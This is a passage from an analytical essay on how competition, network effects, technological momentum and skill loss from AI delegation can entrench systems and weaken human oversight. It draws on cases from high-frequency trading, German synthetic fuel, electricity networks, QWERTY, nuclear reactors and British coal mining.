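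Rivals also usually compete repeatedly. Suppose each insurer keeps its reviewers as long as the other does, and drops them for good once the other has. The first to drop its reviewers then earns an extra 3 that year but loses 2 in every later year, which isn't worthwhile if it values next year's profit at 60% or more of this year's. This deterrent works only if each insurer can see what the other is doing. An insurer that could hide the change for several years would be much more tempted to make it.

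The best measurements of a real race of this kind come from finance. A futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York track the same index of large American companies. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) used exchange records to show that their prices move together over minutes but not over a thousandth of a second. When the futures price rises, a fast enough computer can sell the future and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up. Only the first trader to do this makes the profit, which is almost riskless.

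According to a Richmond Fed summary of the research, the median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while its profitability stayed the same. Firms kept paying more to compete for a profit that didn't grow, though we'd ordinarily expect competition to eliminate it. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and the New York area at a reported cost of $300 million. It cut the round trip from about 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

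Firms continued to race, and in 2022 Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill published a study of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange. The messages included failed attempts to trade, so the researchers could see who had lost each race as well as who had won. They found about one race a minute for each large company's shares. The typical race lasted between five and ten millionths of a second, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses. The researchers estimated that around $5 billion a year was at stake in such races across the world's stock markets.

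A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, so a firm that required someone to approve each of these trades would lose every race. In that sense, competition has made human review of each trade impossible. But there is no sign that the firms ever wanted such review, and people still set the programs' trading limits and can turn the programs off. The measurements are good evidence that competition can force every firm to pay for something that doesn't benefit the firms as a group, but weaker evidence that it makes firms give up oversight they value.

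Budish and colleagues also trace the race to the rule that exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Under this rule, a lead of a millionth of a second can be worth money. They propose collecting orders and matching them in a batch every tenth of a second, which, according to Budish's slides (2016), would replace competition on speed with competition on price. No trading firm can escape the race by slowing down, but an exchange could end it on its own market. Exchanges have a stake in the race, however, because they sell fast connections to the firms in it. The Taiwan Stock Exchange had matched orders in batches for years but moved to continuous trading in 2020.

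People who aren't competing at all can fall into a similar trap if each one's carelessness damages something they share. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies this to people who use AI to produce written work and must decide whether to check it. Hila adapts Arthur's equation, so that when *n* people hand their work over to AI without checking, each gets

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

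where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take and *r* is the benefit of doing what others do. Delegating takes little effort, which makes it attractive. But *P* falls as *n* rises, because unchecked errors spread into the material that everyone draws on and people gradually lose the ability to spot them. (Hila's text allows that quality may rise at first, while the equation has it falling from the start.)

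The equation covers only the people who delegate, so to produce a dilemma we must also specify what happens to those who keep checking. As an example without *r*, suppose 100 people rely on each other's work, and each gets the quality of the work divided by the effort it takes. Quality starts at 12 for everyone and falls by 0.08 each time a person stops checking. A piece of work takes 1 unit of effort without checking and 1.5 with it. If everyone checks, each gets 12/1.5 = 8. The first person to stop gets nearly 12. Each further person also gains by stopping, until nobody checks and each gets 4. If one person then went back to checking, they would get less than 3.

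These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If quality fell by only 0.03 for each person who stopped checking, everyone would end up with 9, and delegation would be an improvement. Hila doesn't measure how fast quality falls or simulate the process. The paper also describes outcomes that avoid the trap, because some users care about understanding their work and keep checking it, or because an institution requires them to.

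### Skill that fades with disuse

The models so far leave people's abilities alone, apart from Hila's remark about spotting errors. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, put ability at the centre. They describe a population by two numbers between 0 and 1: *H*, how well people can do a task unaided, and *D*, the share of the work they delegate to AI. A third number, *K*, stands for how good the AI is. Two equations give the rates at which *H* and *D* change over time:

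d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*²(1 − *D*).

The first term of the top equation represents learning. People learn only from work they do themselves (1 − *D*). They learn faster if they already have some skill (*H*) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − *H*). The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning again. The second term represents forgetting, which speeds up with delegation. In the bottom equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and also when others are delegating.

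The equations have two stable states, one in which people have full skill and delegate nothing, and one in which they have no skill and delegate everything. Which one a population reaches depends on where it starts. With the paper's standard values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5) and an AI with *K* = 0.85, delegation grows whenever *K* − *H* + *D* is positive. For a workplace with a skill of *H* = 0.8 that delegates 10% of its work (*D* = 0.1), the sum is 0.15, so delegation grows and the workplace eventually loses the skill completely. For a workplace with a skill of 0.95 that delegates 2%, the sum is −0.08, and it goes back to doing everything itself. The first workplace's skill rises for a while because its staff are still learning faster than they forget, so a test during those early months would not detect a problem.

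Park and colleagues claim that skill collapses abruptly once *K* passes about 0.85. They base this figure on simulations of 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation and occasional AI failures. Average skill ended above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, at 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, and at 0.16 when it was 0.90. They did not derive the threshold from the equations, but placed it where final skill drops most steeply as *K* rises. Without the random variation, a population that starts with high skill and little delegation stays independent for any *K* below 1. The simulated people started with a skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their work, so the location of the threshold partly reflects that choice. It also shifts with the share of tasks the AI can do, which does not appear in either equation. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis.

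They then estimate *K* for real systems by dividing an AI's score on professional tests by an expert's, which gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for a model from April 2025. By this measure, the world passed the threshold years ago. But exam scores are a poor guide to whether people will hand over their jobs to an AI, and the simulation's time steps don't correspond to any number of months, so we can't say when the collapse should have become visible.

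Their most worrying claim is that the loss is practically irreversible. They put the recovery time at 1/(αε), or 2,000 time steps with the standard values. They write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

The equation does not support this. If the AI disappears, *D* is 0 and the top equation becomes

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*).

The time it takes to go from no skill to a skill of one half is then

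*t* = [ln((0.5 + ε)/0.5) + ln(1/ε)] / (α(1 + ε)) ≈ 4.6/α,

which is about 92 steps. The larger figure reflects the speed of recovery at the very beginning, when it is slowest. But in this model people learn faster as they regain skill, so recovery accelerates. Elsewhere in the same paper, Park and colleagues report a recovery time of 77.8 steps for the same ε, which is also far below 2,000.

Skill recovers about as fast as it is lost. If people with full skill delegate everything for 100 steps, with β at 0.03, their skill falls to about 0.05. If they then do all the work themselves, it reaches one half after about 55 steps and 0.9 after nearly 100. Making ε a hundred times smaller only doubles the time it takes to get from zero to one half, because that time depends on the logarithm of ε. Skill is lost permanently only if both *H* and ε are exactly zero, meaning that nobody can do the task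 and nobody can learn it again.

In this model, then, skill stays lost because people keep delegating. That is plausible, because when the AI is better than they are, anyone who stops delegating gets worse results while relearning. Colleagues may also have all organised their work around the machine, as in Arthur's model, or a competitor may take the business, as in the insurers' dilemma. A skill that people could regain in principle can stay lost for as long as these pressures keep them from practising. Even a recoverable loss can take away effective control, since 92 steps could be far too long for a hospital whose patients need treatment in the meantime.

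The model's connection to data is weak. Park and colleagues took four studies of people, including students, doctors and pilots, who performed worse unaided after using automation, and chose a forgetting rate to match each study. In one, students did 17% worse after four sessions, which gives β = −ln(1 − 0.17)/4 = 0.047 per session. A model with one adjustable number can always match one observation exactly, so the fit would have looked just as good if the students had done 5% or 50% worse. The four studies also provide no data on relearning, which matters most for reversibility. In the pilot study, 38% of the pilots failed certain tasks, and Park and colleagues treat this as a 38% loss of skill across the whole group.

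Their larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounts for about 95% of the variation across 102 scores. But they used the share of each country's population that was online as *D*, and being online is very different from having a machine do one's mathematics. Pupils also sat the last of these PISA tests before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. And because *D* came from data instead of being calculated by the model, the test covers only the equation for skill. It leaves out the equation for delegation, and the threshold comes from the interaction between the two.

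The comparison with other models is also less impressive than it looks. Park and colleagues count three adjustable numbers in their own model and 16 in a rival that assumes steady exponential decline, mostly because the rival has a separate starting level for each country. Their own model also needs a starting level for each country, but they leave these out of the count. They accept that the pandemic, curriculum changes and other trends may have contributed to the falling scores, and that the data can't establish a cause.

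Losing a skill may not matter if people use the time to improve another. Someone who stops doing arithmetic by hand, for example, may become better at statistics. Park and colleagues tested this in a model where people have two skills and a fixed amount of time. Total ability rose slightly when AI took over only one skill and people put the spare time into the other, but both skills declined when AI became good at both. The decline depends on there being nothing else worth learning, which the model assumes by including only two skills.

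The paper's remedy is regular practice. With *K* at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raises their final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but people still end up with less than a third of full skill. In the simulations, they have to do 40% of tasks without AI to end up with just over half.

In these models, lock-in depends on how much another user is worth compared with people's own preferences, races depend on how much business a firm gains by removing a check compared with what its mistakes cost, and loss of skill depends on how fast people relearn compared with how fast they forget. Researchers have measured the trading race in detail, but nobody has measured these quantities across a representative range of systems, so we can't use the models to estimate how common these problems are. For skill,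 Park and colleagues recommend randomised trials that vary people's access to AI and follow their abilities over time, which would at least show whether the learning and forgetting rates in their model are realistic.

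## Historical cases of systems that became hard to redirect

In Arthur's model, people choose a technology and then do nothing more to keep it dominant. The American historian Thomas Hughes studied power networks and chemical works, whose engineers, managers and investors worked hard to keep their systems growing. He called the result technological momentum.

### What accumulates as a system grows

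In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification between 1880 and 1930, Hughes describes momentum as a mass with a speed and a direction. The mass includes companies, government agencies, professional societies and engineering schools as well as machines and buildings. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, a summary of the book, attributes the resistance to change to groups that would lose something if the system changed direction. Engineers have learned particular ways of approaching problems, manufacturers have built factories to make the system's special parts, and investors have put money into equipment already in place.

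Elmer Sperry was an American inventor best known for a gyrocompass that worked on iron ships, where magnetic compasses had become unreliable. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, says that Sperry seldom found an established manufacturer willing to abandon a product line in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital. Sperry therefore repeatedly had to set up a new company to make and sell his inventions.

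A young system is easier to redirect because there are fewer people to persuade and there is less equipment to scrap. In the 1880s an electricity company with a few hundred customers could choose between direct and alternating current. Forty years later, switching from one to the other would have affected every motor and meter in the city and the training of everyone who repaired them. In a 1994 essay, Hughes suggested that writers who emphasise social choice are mostly right about young systems, and those who emphasise the power of technology are mostly right about mature ones.

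Equipment alone can have some of this effect. During the First World War, the American government began building a dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to power a factory making nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished, and Congress argued for years over what to do with it. In 1933 Congress made it part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal programme for electricity, flood control and regional development.

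Technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society follows, does not distinguish between young and mature systems. Hughes thought that people create momentum and can also stop it. In American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he rejects the idea that technology is a juggernaut, and the magazine cites his account of nervous town councils that delayed electrification in England for years.

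The short essay *Momentum* comes closer to determinism. It says that large systems "overwhelm the puny protests of human beings", and defines path dependence as being unable to return to rejected alternatives, a much stronger definition than David's. One of its examples is the electricity industry's attachment to huge central generators when solar power was already proving efficient. Solar has since become the world's largest source of new generating capacity, so it was possible to return to a rejected alternative, although many solar farms are large and feed the same grids.

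### How a German chemical company came to make petrol

Hughes first set out the idea in a 1969 article about hydrogenation (combining substances with hydrogen) in Germany between 1898 and 1933. Before the First World War, German farmers depended on nitrates from Chile for fertiliser. The chemical company BASF learned to make ammonia instead by combining hydrogen with nitrogen from the air at about 200 times atmospheric pressure. Carl Bosch, who led the engineering, had to develop steel vessels that hydrogen would not weaken and train people to run them. The first plant opened in 1913. During the war the army needed nitrates for explosives, and BASF built a larger works at Leuna.

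After the war, BASF's high-pressure specialists looked for other things to make. They started producing methanol in 1923 and then turned to petrol. Stranges (1984), in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*, explains that petrol was attractive because Germany was using more and more liquid fuel and had plenty of coal to make it from. Stranges notes in a later history that Germany had almost no oil of its own. The chemist Friedrich Bergius had patented a way of turning coal into oil with hydrogen, but had not made it commercially successful. BASF obtained rights to his patents in 1925, the year it merged with other companies to form IG Farben, and the new company began making petrol at Leuna in 1927.

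The price of oil then collapsed because of new American oilfields and the Depression. Petrol from Leuna could not compete with imports without state help. The German government raised import duties. In 1932, two representatives of IG Farben visited Adolf Hitler and learned that he favoured synthetic fuel. In December 1933, the company signed an agreement with his government to more than triple the plant's capacity. The state would guarantee the company, for ten years, a price that covered its costs plus a 5% return.

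Hughes concluded that the company's skills and plant had pushed it towards a project that eventually needed a political bargain to survive. This could have happened without anyone at the company being a Nazi. Hayes argues in *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch* that although Bosch opposed the Nazis, his ideas about industry and scientific progress helped the regime recruit his colleague Krauch and much of the chemical industry.

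Momentum explains the company's 1932 decision about whether to keep the existing plant open better than it explains the decision to enlarge it. The money for building the plant was already spent, so running it could make sense if petrol sold for more than the cost of coal, wages and repairs, or if closing would be expensive. Enlarging the plant needed new money, and the state's guarantee matters more to that decision than anything the company had built before. Hayes cites evidence that IG Farben had still not recovered its costs by 1945.

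Other companies also built hydrogenation plants in the 1930s. Stranges lists one owned by five mining and steel companies, which had no team of high-pressure chemists to keep busy. A government preparing for war without oil would have wanted synthetic fuel from somebody. Momentum therefore explains why there was a working process in 1932 and people eager to promote it, but not the scale of what followed. Hayes calls Hughes's article excellent and path-breaking, but says his own later research supersedes it.

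According to *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis, Vol. 163*, Germany made 18 million tonnes of fuel by hydrogenation between 1939 and 1945, and 3 million by a rival process. The Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* credits the hydrogenation works with keeping Germany in the war. Production ended when the Allies banned it in 1945, arguing that the Nazis had created the industry for strategic reasons and that Germany had better uses for its coal.

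Specialists can influence what a customer asks for even when they have no large plant to protect. Hughes describes research by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie on the guidance systems of American missiles. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory was good at making missiles accurate, and it sometimes put accuracy ahead of cost and reliability, which other laboratories put first. MacKenzie found that military objectives influenced the level of accuracy that engineers worked towards, and that greater accuracy also changed the objectives.

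### The same electricity in different cities

Early in the twentieth century, a single system with a few large power stations supplied Chicago's electricity. Greater London had 65 suppliers and 70 smaller generating stations. Hughes counts ten frequencies there, and 24 voltages for local distribution alone. A Londoner could use one kind of electricity to make toast, another at the office, a third under the street lights on the way home, and a fourth to read by in the evening.

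British scientists and engineers were as capable as American ones and bought some of the same equipment. Hughes blames the difference between the two countries' electricity supply on laws that Parliament had passed since 1882. These laws tied supply to local government boundaries, partly because a parish or county could not easily regulate or buy a network that extended far beyond its borders. The Institution of Electrical Engineers complained about "arbitrary boundaries, mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin".

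Small networks made electricity expensive because their equipment stood idle most of the time. Suppose a residential district needs 1,000 kilowatts in the evening and 200 during the day, and a neighboring business district needs the reverse. Two separate suppliers must each build 1,000 kilowatts of capacity, but a single supplier serving both needs only 1,200. Chicago's supplier gained a great deal from sharing capacity this way. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* adds that London's arrangement held back its industry while Chicago's grew rapidly, but the two cities differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show much.

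The comparison is better evidence against determinism, since engineers with the same knowledge built very different systems. Berlin, which had a third set of political arrangements, ended up with a few large central stations, rather like Chicago. Geography can also make systems differ. Hughes describes how Robert Fulton tried to introduce the Hudson River's deep, narrow steamboats on the Mississippi, where local builders' shallow boats soon replaced them.

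London's system also became hard to change. Parliament created a national grid in 1926, but engineers were still converting the last areas to a common frequency in the 1940s. Japan never adopted a common frequency. Early power companies in the east bought German generators running at 50 cycles a second, while those in the west bought American ones running at 60. Neither frequency is clearly better, but using both limits how much power the two regions can share. After the tsunami of 2011 shut down power stations in the east, converters could bring in only about a gigawatt from the west.

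London's councils were an obstacle to the engineers, but they were trying to control a service that people were coming to depend on. One drawback of that control was higher prices. The engineers wanted political boundaries to give way to the needs of the network. This resembles what Winner called reverse adaptation, except that the engineers argued for it openly for decades and Parliament eventually agreed to much of it.

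### QWERTY and the missing better keyboard

Economists have long argued about the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, a 1985 article by Paul David, used the standard English layout as an example of a historical accident that lasted. Christopher Latham Sholes developed the layout in the 1870s for a machine whose metal type bars jammed when neighbouring bars rose in quick succession. David believed that Sholes had arranged the keys to reduce the jams. Later machines solved the problem in other ways and rivals offered different keyboards, but by the 1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

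David gave three reasons. First, a keyboard is useful only with a typist who knows it. Second, as more typists learned QWERTY, employers had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which gave new typists more reason to learn it. Third, retraining a typist was expensive, while rearranging the keys of a new machine was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

The example became famous because a better keyboard apparently existed. August Dvorak, a professor of education, patented a layout in 1936 that put the most common letters under the strongest fingers. David cited US Navy experiments suggesting that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

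*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) re-examined a navy study of Dvorak's keyboard and QWERTY. The navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours of practice. Another 18 typists received extra training on QWERTY and improved only from 29 to 37 after 158 hours. But these results were not comparable, because the navy compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group it used averages of the first four tests and the last four, which hid some of the improvement. The paper also noted reports that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had run the experiments himself.

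A 1956 government study found the opposite. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on Dvorak's keyboard. When they then trained further alongside a group of QWERTY typists, the QWERTY group improved faster. Dvorak's supporters, in turn, accused the study's author of bias. Ergonomists cited by Liebowitz and Margolis later estimated Dvorak's advantage at about 2% to 6%.

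With an advantage that small, most people have little reason to retrain. A typist who spends 100 hours retraining and then works 5% faster must type for about 2,000 hours to recover the time. This would take a full-time typist over a year, and someone who types for an hour a day more than five years.

Liebowitz and Margolis later divided path dependence into three degrees. In the first, early events decide the outcome but nobody is worse off. In the second, people choose sensibly with the information they have, and regret it when they learn more. In the third, people fail to adopt a better arrangement even though they could have known about it and adopting it would have been worthwhile. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common but doubt that anyone has found a convincing case of the third.

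By this scheme, the original choice of QWERTY is at worst second degree, because Dvorak's layout did not exist for another sixty years. Its survival would be third degree only if switching to another layout were worthwhile. The evidence on typing speed suggests it isn't, at least for people who already type well. The classification is less helpful for deciding whether a system constrains its users, because a second-degree mistake may be nobody's fault and still be very hard to live with.

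Historians have also questioned David's account of how QWERTY began. In 2011 Koichi and Motoko Yasuoka argued that the layout developed in response to the needs of early users, including telegraph operators, and not to prevent jams. In 2013 Neil Kay argued that it suited machines with type bars so well that it would win almost every time if history were rerun. The two accounts can't both be right about the jams. If Kay is right, QWERTY's early success was not an accident, but this would not explain why people still use the layout on telephones.

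Since the 1980s, computer users have been able to change their keyboard layout in software and still exchange documents with everyone else. QWERTY therefore no longer fits the definition of lock-in very well, because a person who preferred Dvorak's keyboard could gain by switching even if nobody else did. The remaining obstacles are the ordinary effort of learning a new layout and the small benefit of doing so.

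### How submarines influenced power stations

Nuclear reactors are a more serious example, because builders cannot change a reactor's design as easily as a software setting. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow down the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or graphite cooled by gas.

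Hughes describes an early dispute, during the Second World War, over how to cool the American reactors that would make plutonium for bombs. Engineers at DuPont preferred gas, the physicist Leo Szilard wanted liquid bismuth, and his colleague Eugene Wigner recommended water, which the project adopted. Hughes attributes the disagreement largely to their professional backgrounds. Szilard, for example, had already patented a refrigerator cooled by liquid metal.

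*Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), by the economist Robin Cowan, attributes the later success of light water reactors to decisions by the American navy. Admiral Hyman Rickover needed a reactor small enough for a submarine and reliable enough to use at sea. The navy tried both water and liquid sodium as coolants, had trouble with sodium, and chose water. When the government wanted to demonstrate civilian nuclear power quickly in the 1950s, Rickover's team and the manufacturer Westinghouse already had a water-cooled design they could adapt. Their power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, opened in 1957.

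The US government then increased light water's lead by subsidising early reactors at home and encouraging European countries to buy American designs. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete power stations at fixed prices. They lost heavily on them, but the orders gave both companies experience and convinced other buyers that light water would win. By the time rival designs were ready to compete, utilities, suppliers and regulators were used to light water.

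This is close to Arthur's model, with the navy as the first adopter. An important difference is that the companies deliberately sold at a loss to build up their lead. The early choice also met submarines' need for a compact reactor, which power stations don't share because they have plenty of room.

The rejected reactor designs had both advantages and problems. Cowan reports that many considered light water inferior to them. Canada's heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium and refuel without shutting down, and in the 1980s they were among the most reliable in the world. Gas-cooled reactors run hotter, so they turn more of their heat into electricity. But Ontario's heavy-water reactors later needed expensive repairs to their pressure tubes, and Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors were notoriously late. Dungeness B, ordered in 1965, first supplied electricity in 1983. A gas-cooled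 reactor at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado was out of service for most of its ten years of commercial operation.

These failures don't settle the question, because designs that engineers have built only a few times tend to have more problems. With as much money and practice as light-water reactors received, gas-cooled reactors might have become excellent, or they might have continued to disappoint. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the evidence is consistent with first- or second-degree path dependence. Establishing the third degree would require showing that buyers in the 1960s could have known that another design was worth its extra development costs.

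There is also some doubt about whether experience made light-water reactors cheaper, as the theory requires. In 2010 Arnulf Grubler found that construction costs in France rose as the country built more of them, although official French figures published in 2012 suggested a smaller rise. If buyers got little benefit from experience, they may have stayed with light water because suppliers offered it and regulators knew how to license it. This would still be momentum in Hughes's sense, but not the mechanism in Arthur's equations.

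Canada stayed with heavy-water reactors, and Britain continued with gas-cooled ones for decades. Reactors, like the electricity networks of London and Chicago, took different forms where governments wanted them to and were willing to pay.

### Systems that lasted and systems that didn't

Case histories can establish the order of events, which matters in any argument about path dependence, and the motives behind them. Cowan's argument depends on knowing that the navy chose its reactor before utilities did, and for different reasons. Later researchers can also check the work. Liebowitz and Margolis found the flaws in the naval typing study by reading the original report.

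But nobody can estimate how common momentum is from these cases. Historians write about QWERTY because it survived, and they give only a few lines each to the other layouts of the 1880s, whose makers also had factories and trained typists. A fair estimate would need something like a list of every streetcar company operating in 1900 and a record of what happened to each, including those that gave up or switched to buses without a struggle.

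*Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) corrects some of this bias because it examines what happens to large systems after they mature. Hughes's account runs from invention through growth to momentum and a distinctive local style. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting add three further phases, which can overlap or occur in a different order.

In reconfiguration, the people in charge change the system and mostly keep control of it. British electricity, gas and telephone companies, for example, expanded their networks and then concentrated on profitable customers. They discouraged poorer ones with high deposits and with prepayment meters, which cut people off when their money ran out. A system can therefore be flexible for its owners while leaving its users with less choice.

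In contestation, somebody challenges that control, sometimes suddenly. A broken rail caused a fatal train crash at Hatfield, England, in October 2000, and by the end of November inspectors had found cracks at 3,400 sites on the network. The crisis led to changes in how the railways were financed and organised. Contestation can also be slow, as it was in South Africa, where the state electricity company Eskom controlled almost the whole system. A government programme bought more than 5,000 megawatts of capacity from 77 independent projects, and bids for wind and solar power fell by over half in three years. Eskom responded by delaying the contracts, and the government finally had them signed in 2018.

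Sovacool and colleagues conclude that a system continues because those who benefit from it keep spending resources to protect it. Eskom's managers, for example, had to keep finding ways to hold back their competitors. The physical metaphor is misleading on this point, because a moving object needs no help to continue.

Protection of this kind sometimes fails, and the system declines. In 1914 streetcars provided all the public transport in American cities. Their owners had tracks, power supplies and trained staff, and they used the law to put most competing unlicensed taxis out of business. Yet by 1937 only 4% of cities with public transport relied on streetcars alone, and half used only buses. Passengers did not have to wait for one another to switch, because someone who took a faster bus lost nothing if their neighbours still took the streetcar.

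Decline has usually been slower. French railways carried over 70% of the country's land freight in the 1920s and less than 40% by the 1970s, and the network still exists. British coal shrank from the 1930s to the 2010s under pressure from smog laws, cheap oil and gas, a hostile government and the privatisation of electricity. Annual production fell from 44 million tonnes in 1995 to 9 million in 2015.

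Sovacool and colleagues say that fully established systems rarely declined completely in the past century. This gives Hughes only limited support, because they chose their cases to illustrate the phases and did not count how many systems went through each phase. Their examples still show that systems can lose momentum without a war or a ban, usually when an attractive alternative is available.

In all three cases of decline, the alternative was another large system. When Burlington, Vermont, retired its last streetcar in August 1929, residents burned it and celebrated the freedom of the automobile. *Momentum* describes how most American cities later developed suburbs too spread out for buses and trolleys to serve, where daily life requires a car.

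## Workplace studies of machines that set the terms of work

Cities differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much their power stations or streetcars contribute to the differences. Workplaces are smaller, and researchers can sometimes find two that use the same machine and watch what people do in each. If the two organise the work differently, the machine's technical requirements cannot alone have determined how it is organised.

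### Two ways to work a coal face

In 1951 Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described what happened in British coal mines when conveyor belts and mechanical coal cutters arrived. Under the older "hand-got" method, two or three men worked a short stretch of coal together. They chose their own partners, agreed a price with management, did every job from cutting the coal to propping up the roof, and slowed down when conditions were bad.

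The mechanised longwall method opened a single face up to 200 yards long, which about 40 men worked over three shifts. Ten men cut under the coal and bored holes for explosives, another ten moved the conveyor forward and enlarged the tunnels, and 20 shovelled the coal onto the conveyor. Each group had its own task and rate of pay, and many never met the men whose work they depended on. The fillers, who did the shovelling, were in the worst position, because each had to clear his own stretch alone, whatever state the earlier shifts had left it in, and any coal he didn't clear held up the next shift.

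Trist and Bamforth reported that output was disappointing for such equipment, and that men coped with the strain by settling on a low norm of production, blaming other shifts and taking days off. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems* says the change tore apart the social structure of the workers it was supposed to benefit. But the 1951 article relied mainly on conversations with about 20 people who knew the work, and it did not compare longwall faces organised in different ways, so it could not show whether the trouble came from the machinery or from how managers had divided up the jobs.

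In a later Tavistock study, reported in *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. McLennan's *British Coal Industries* places the study in north-west Durham. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each paid separately for a single task. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed one team, shared their earnings equally and decided among themselves who did what. They rotated through jobs and shifts, and a shift that finished early went on to the next task.

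| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Face time spent on work outside the normal cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Weeks without losing a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Tons per man per shift | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 67–78% | 95% |

Most of the extra work on the conventional face was work one group had made for another. Fillers left an average of 11% of the coal behind, for example, and the men who moved the conveyor had to clear it first. They put up with this because they got paid for it.

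The tonnage figures exaggerate the composite team's lead. Its coal was thicker, and the system for hauling coal away worked better at its pit. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each face could have produced in its own conditions. With full allowance for the haulage, the lead shrinks from about 50% to about 20%. The researchers thought this allowance might be too generous, because some of the haulage trouble arose when managers took repair crews away to help faces that had fallen behind.

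The composite team also differed from the other in that its members had chosen one another, could do several jobs and shared a bonus. Any of these differences might explain the results. A second comparison, between two composite faces side by side in one pit, removes some of the doubt. The teams had the same pay agreement, equipment and qualifications, but on one face each man mostly kept to a single job, while on the other the men rotated. The rotating team mined 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, or 20 to 30 tons a week. When the seam became harder to work, one-day absences doubled on the first face and hardly changed on the second. Rotation seems to have helped men bear the strain without adding much to output, so the large gap in the first comparison probably came more from shared pay and responsibility.

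The machinery did determine some parts of the work. Men had to undercut the coal before they could blast it, and clear it before they could move the conveyor, and the pit raised coal only at certain times of day. But nobody had to split the work among 14 groups or settle their pay with a list of 170 items; the composite agreement had seven items.

The managers had not regarded this arrangement as a choice, and had come to treat its effects as the natural limit of the equipment. They had recommended the conventional face to the researchers as a "very normal and well established" operation, and when they saw the results, they first tried to explain them away as a special case.

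Changing the arrangement was still difficult. Negotiations over composite working took a year and might have failed without support from senior management. Some of the deputies, the first-line supervisors, felt that their jobs had vanished, and one of the three managers above them became unnecessary. Trist, Higgin and colleagues trace composite working to an older tradition in which a small group did the whole job, so the miners had something to build on.

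### The same scanner in two hospitals

The American sociologist Stephen Barley made a similar comparison in the 1980s, when two Massachusetts hospitals acquired the same kind of CT scanner, which uses X-rays to image slices of the body. For nearly nine months after the scanners came into use, he watched the radiologists, who are doctors, and the technologists, who operate the machines. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) describes in detail what he saw.

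One hospital, which Barley called Suburban, hired a radiologist and two technologists who already knew CT, and added two technologists who did not. For three weeks the radiologist explained what he wanted and increasingly solved problems with the technologists. Then five radiologists with no CT experience began taking turns in the unit. The technologists knew more than these radiologists, taught them discreetly and sometimes even interpreted scans for them. The radiologists found this humiliating and blamed the technologists for faults in the equipment. Eventually the radiologists stayed in their office, and the technologists made the routine decisions about scanning.

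At the other hospital, Urban, the doctors had the expertise and all eight technologists were new to CT. The doctors gave orders without reasons, contradicted themselves and often took over the controls. The technologists saw no pattern in the orders, so they kept asking what to do, and the doctors concluded that they weren't trying to learn. The technologists gained some independence only after two changes. The doctors transferred the four technologists they considered least competent, and inexperienced radiologists also began to take turns in CT. Even then, the doctors stayed in the room and kept more of the decisions than at Suburban.

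The scanner evidently didn't require either division of authority. But this is weaker evidence of choice than the coal study provides, because nobody at Suburban decided that technologists should run the scans. Managers decided on a staff rota, and technologists came to run the scans because of how knowledge was divided among the staff. The rules gave doctors the higher authority at both hospitals, but doctors who did not understand the machine lost some control over its use, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict.

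Black and colleagues turned Barley's account into a simulation in which people gain expertise by doing the work. They found that a hospital is likely to benefit soonest when doctors and technologists have a balance of expertise in running the scanner. This plausibly explains the difference between the two hospitals, but they built the simulation from those hospitals and so can't use them as an independent test.

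### Why numerical control won

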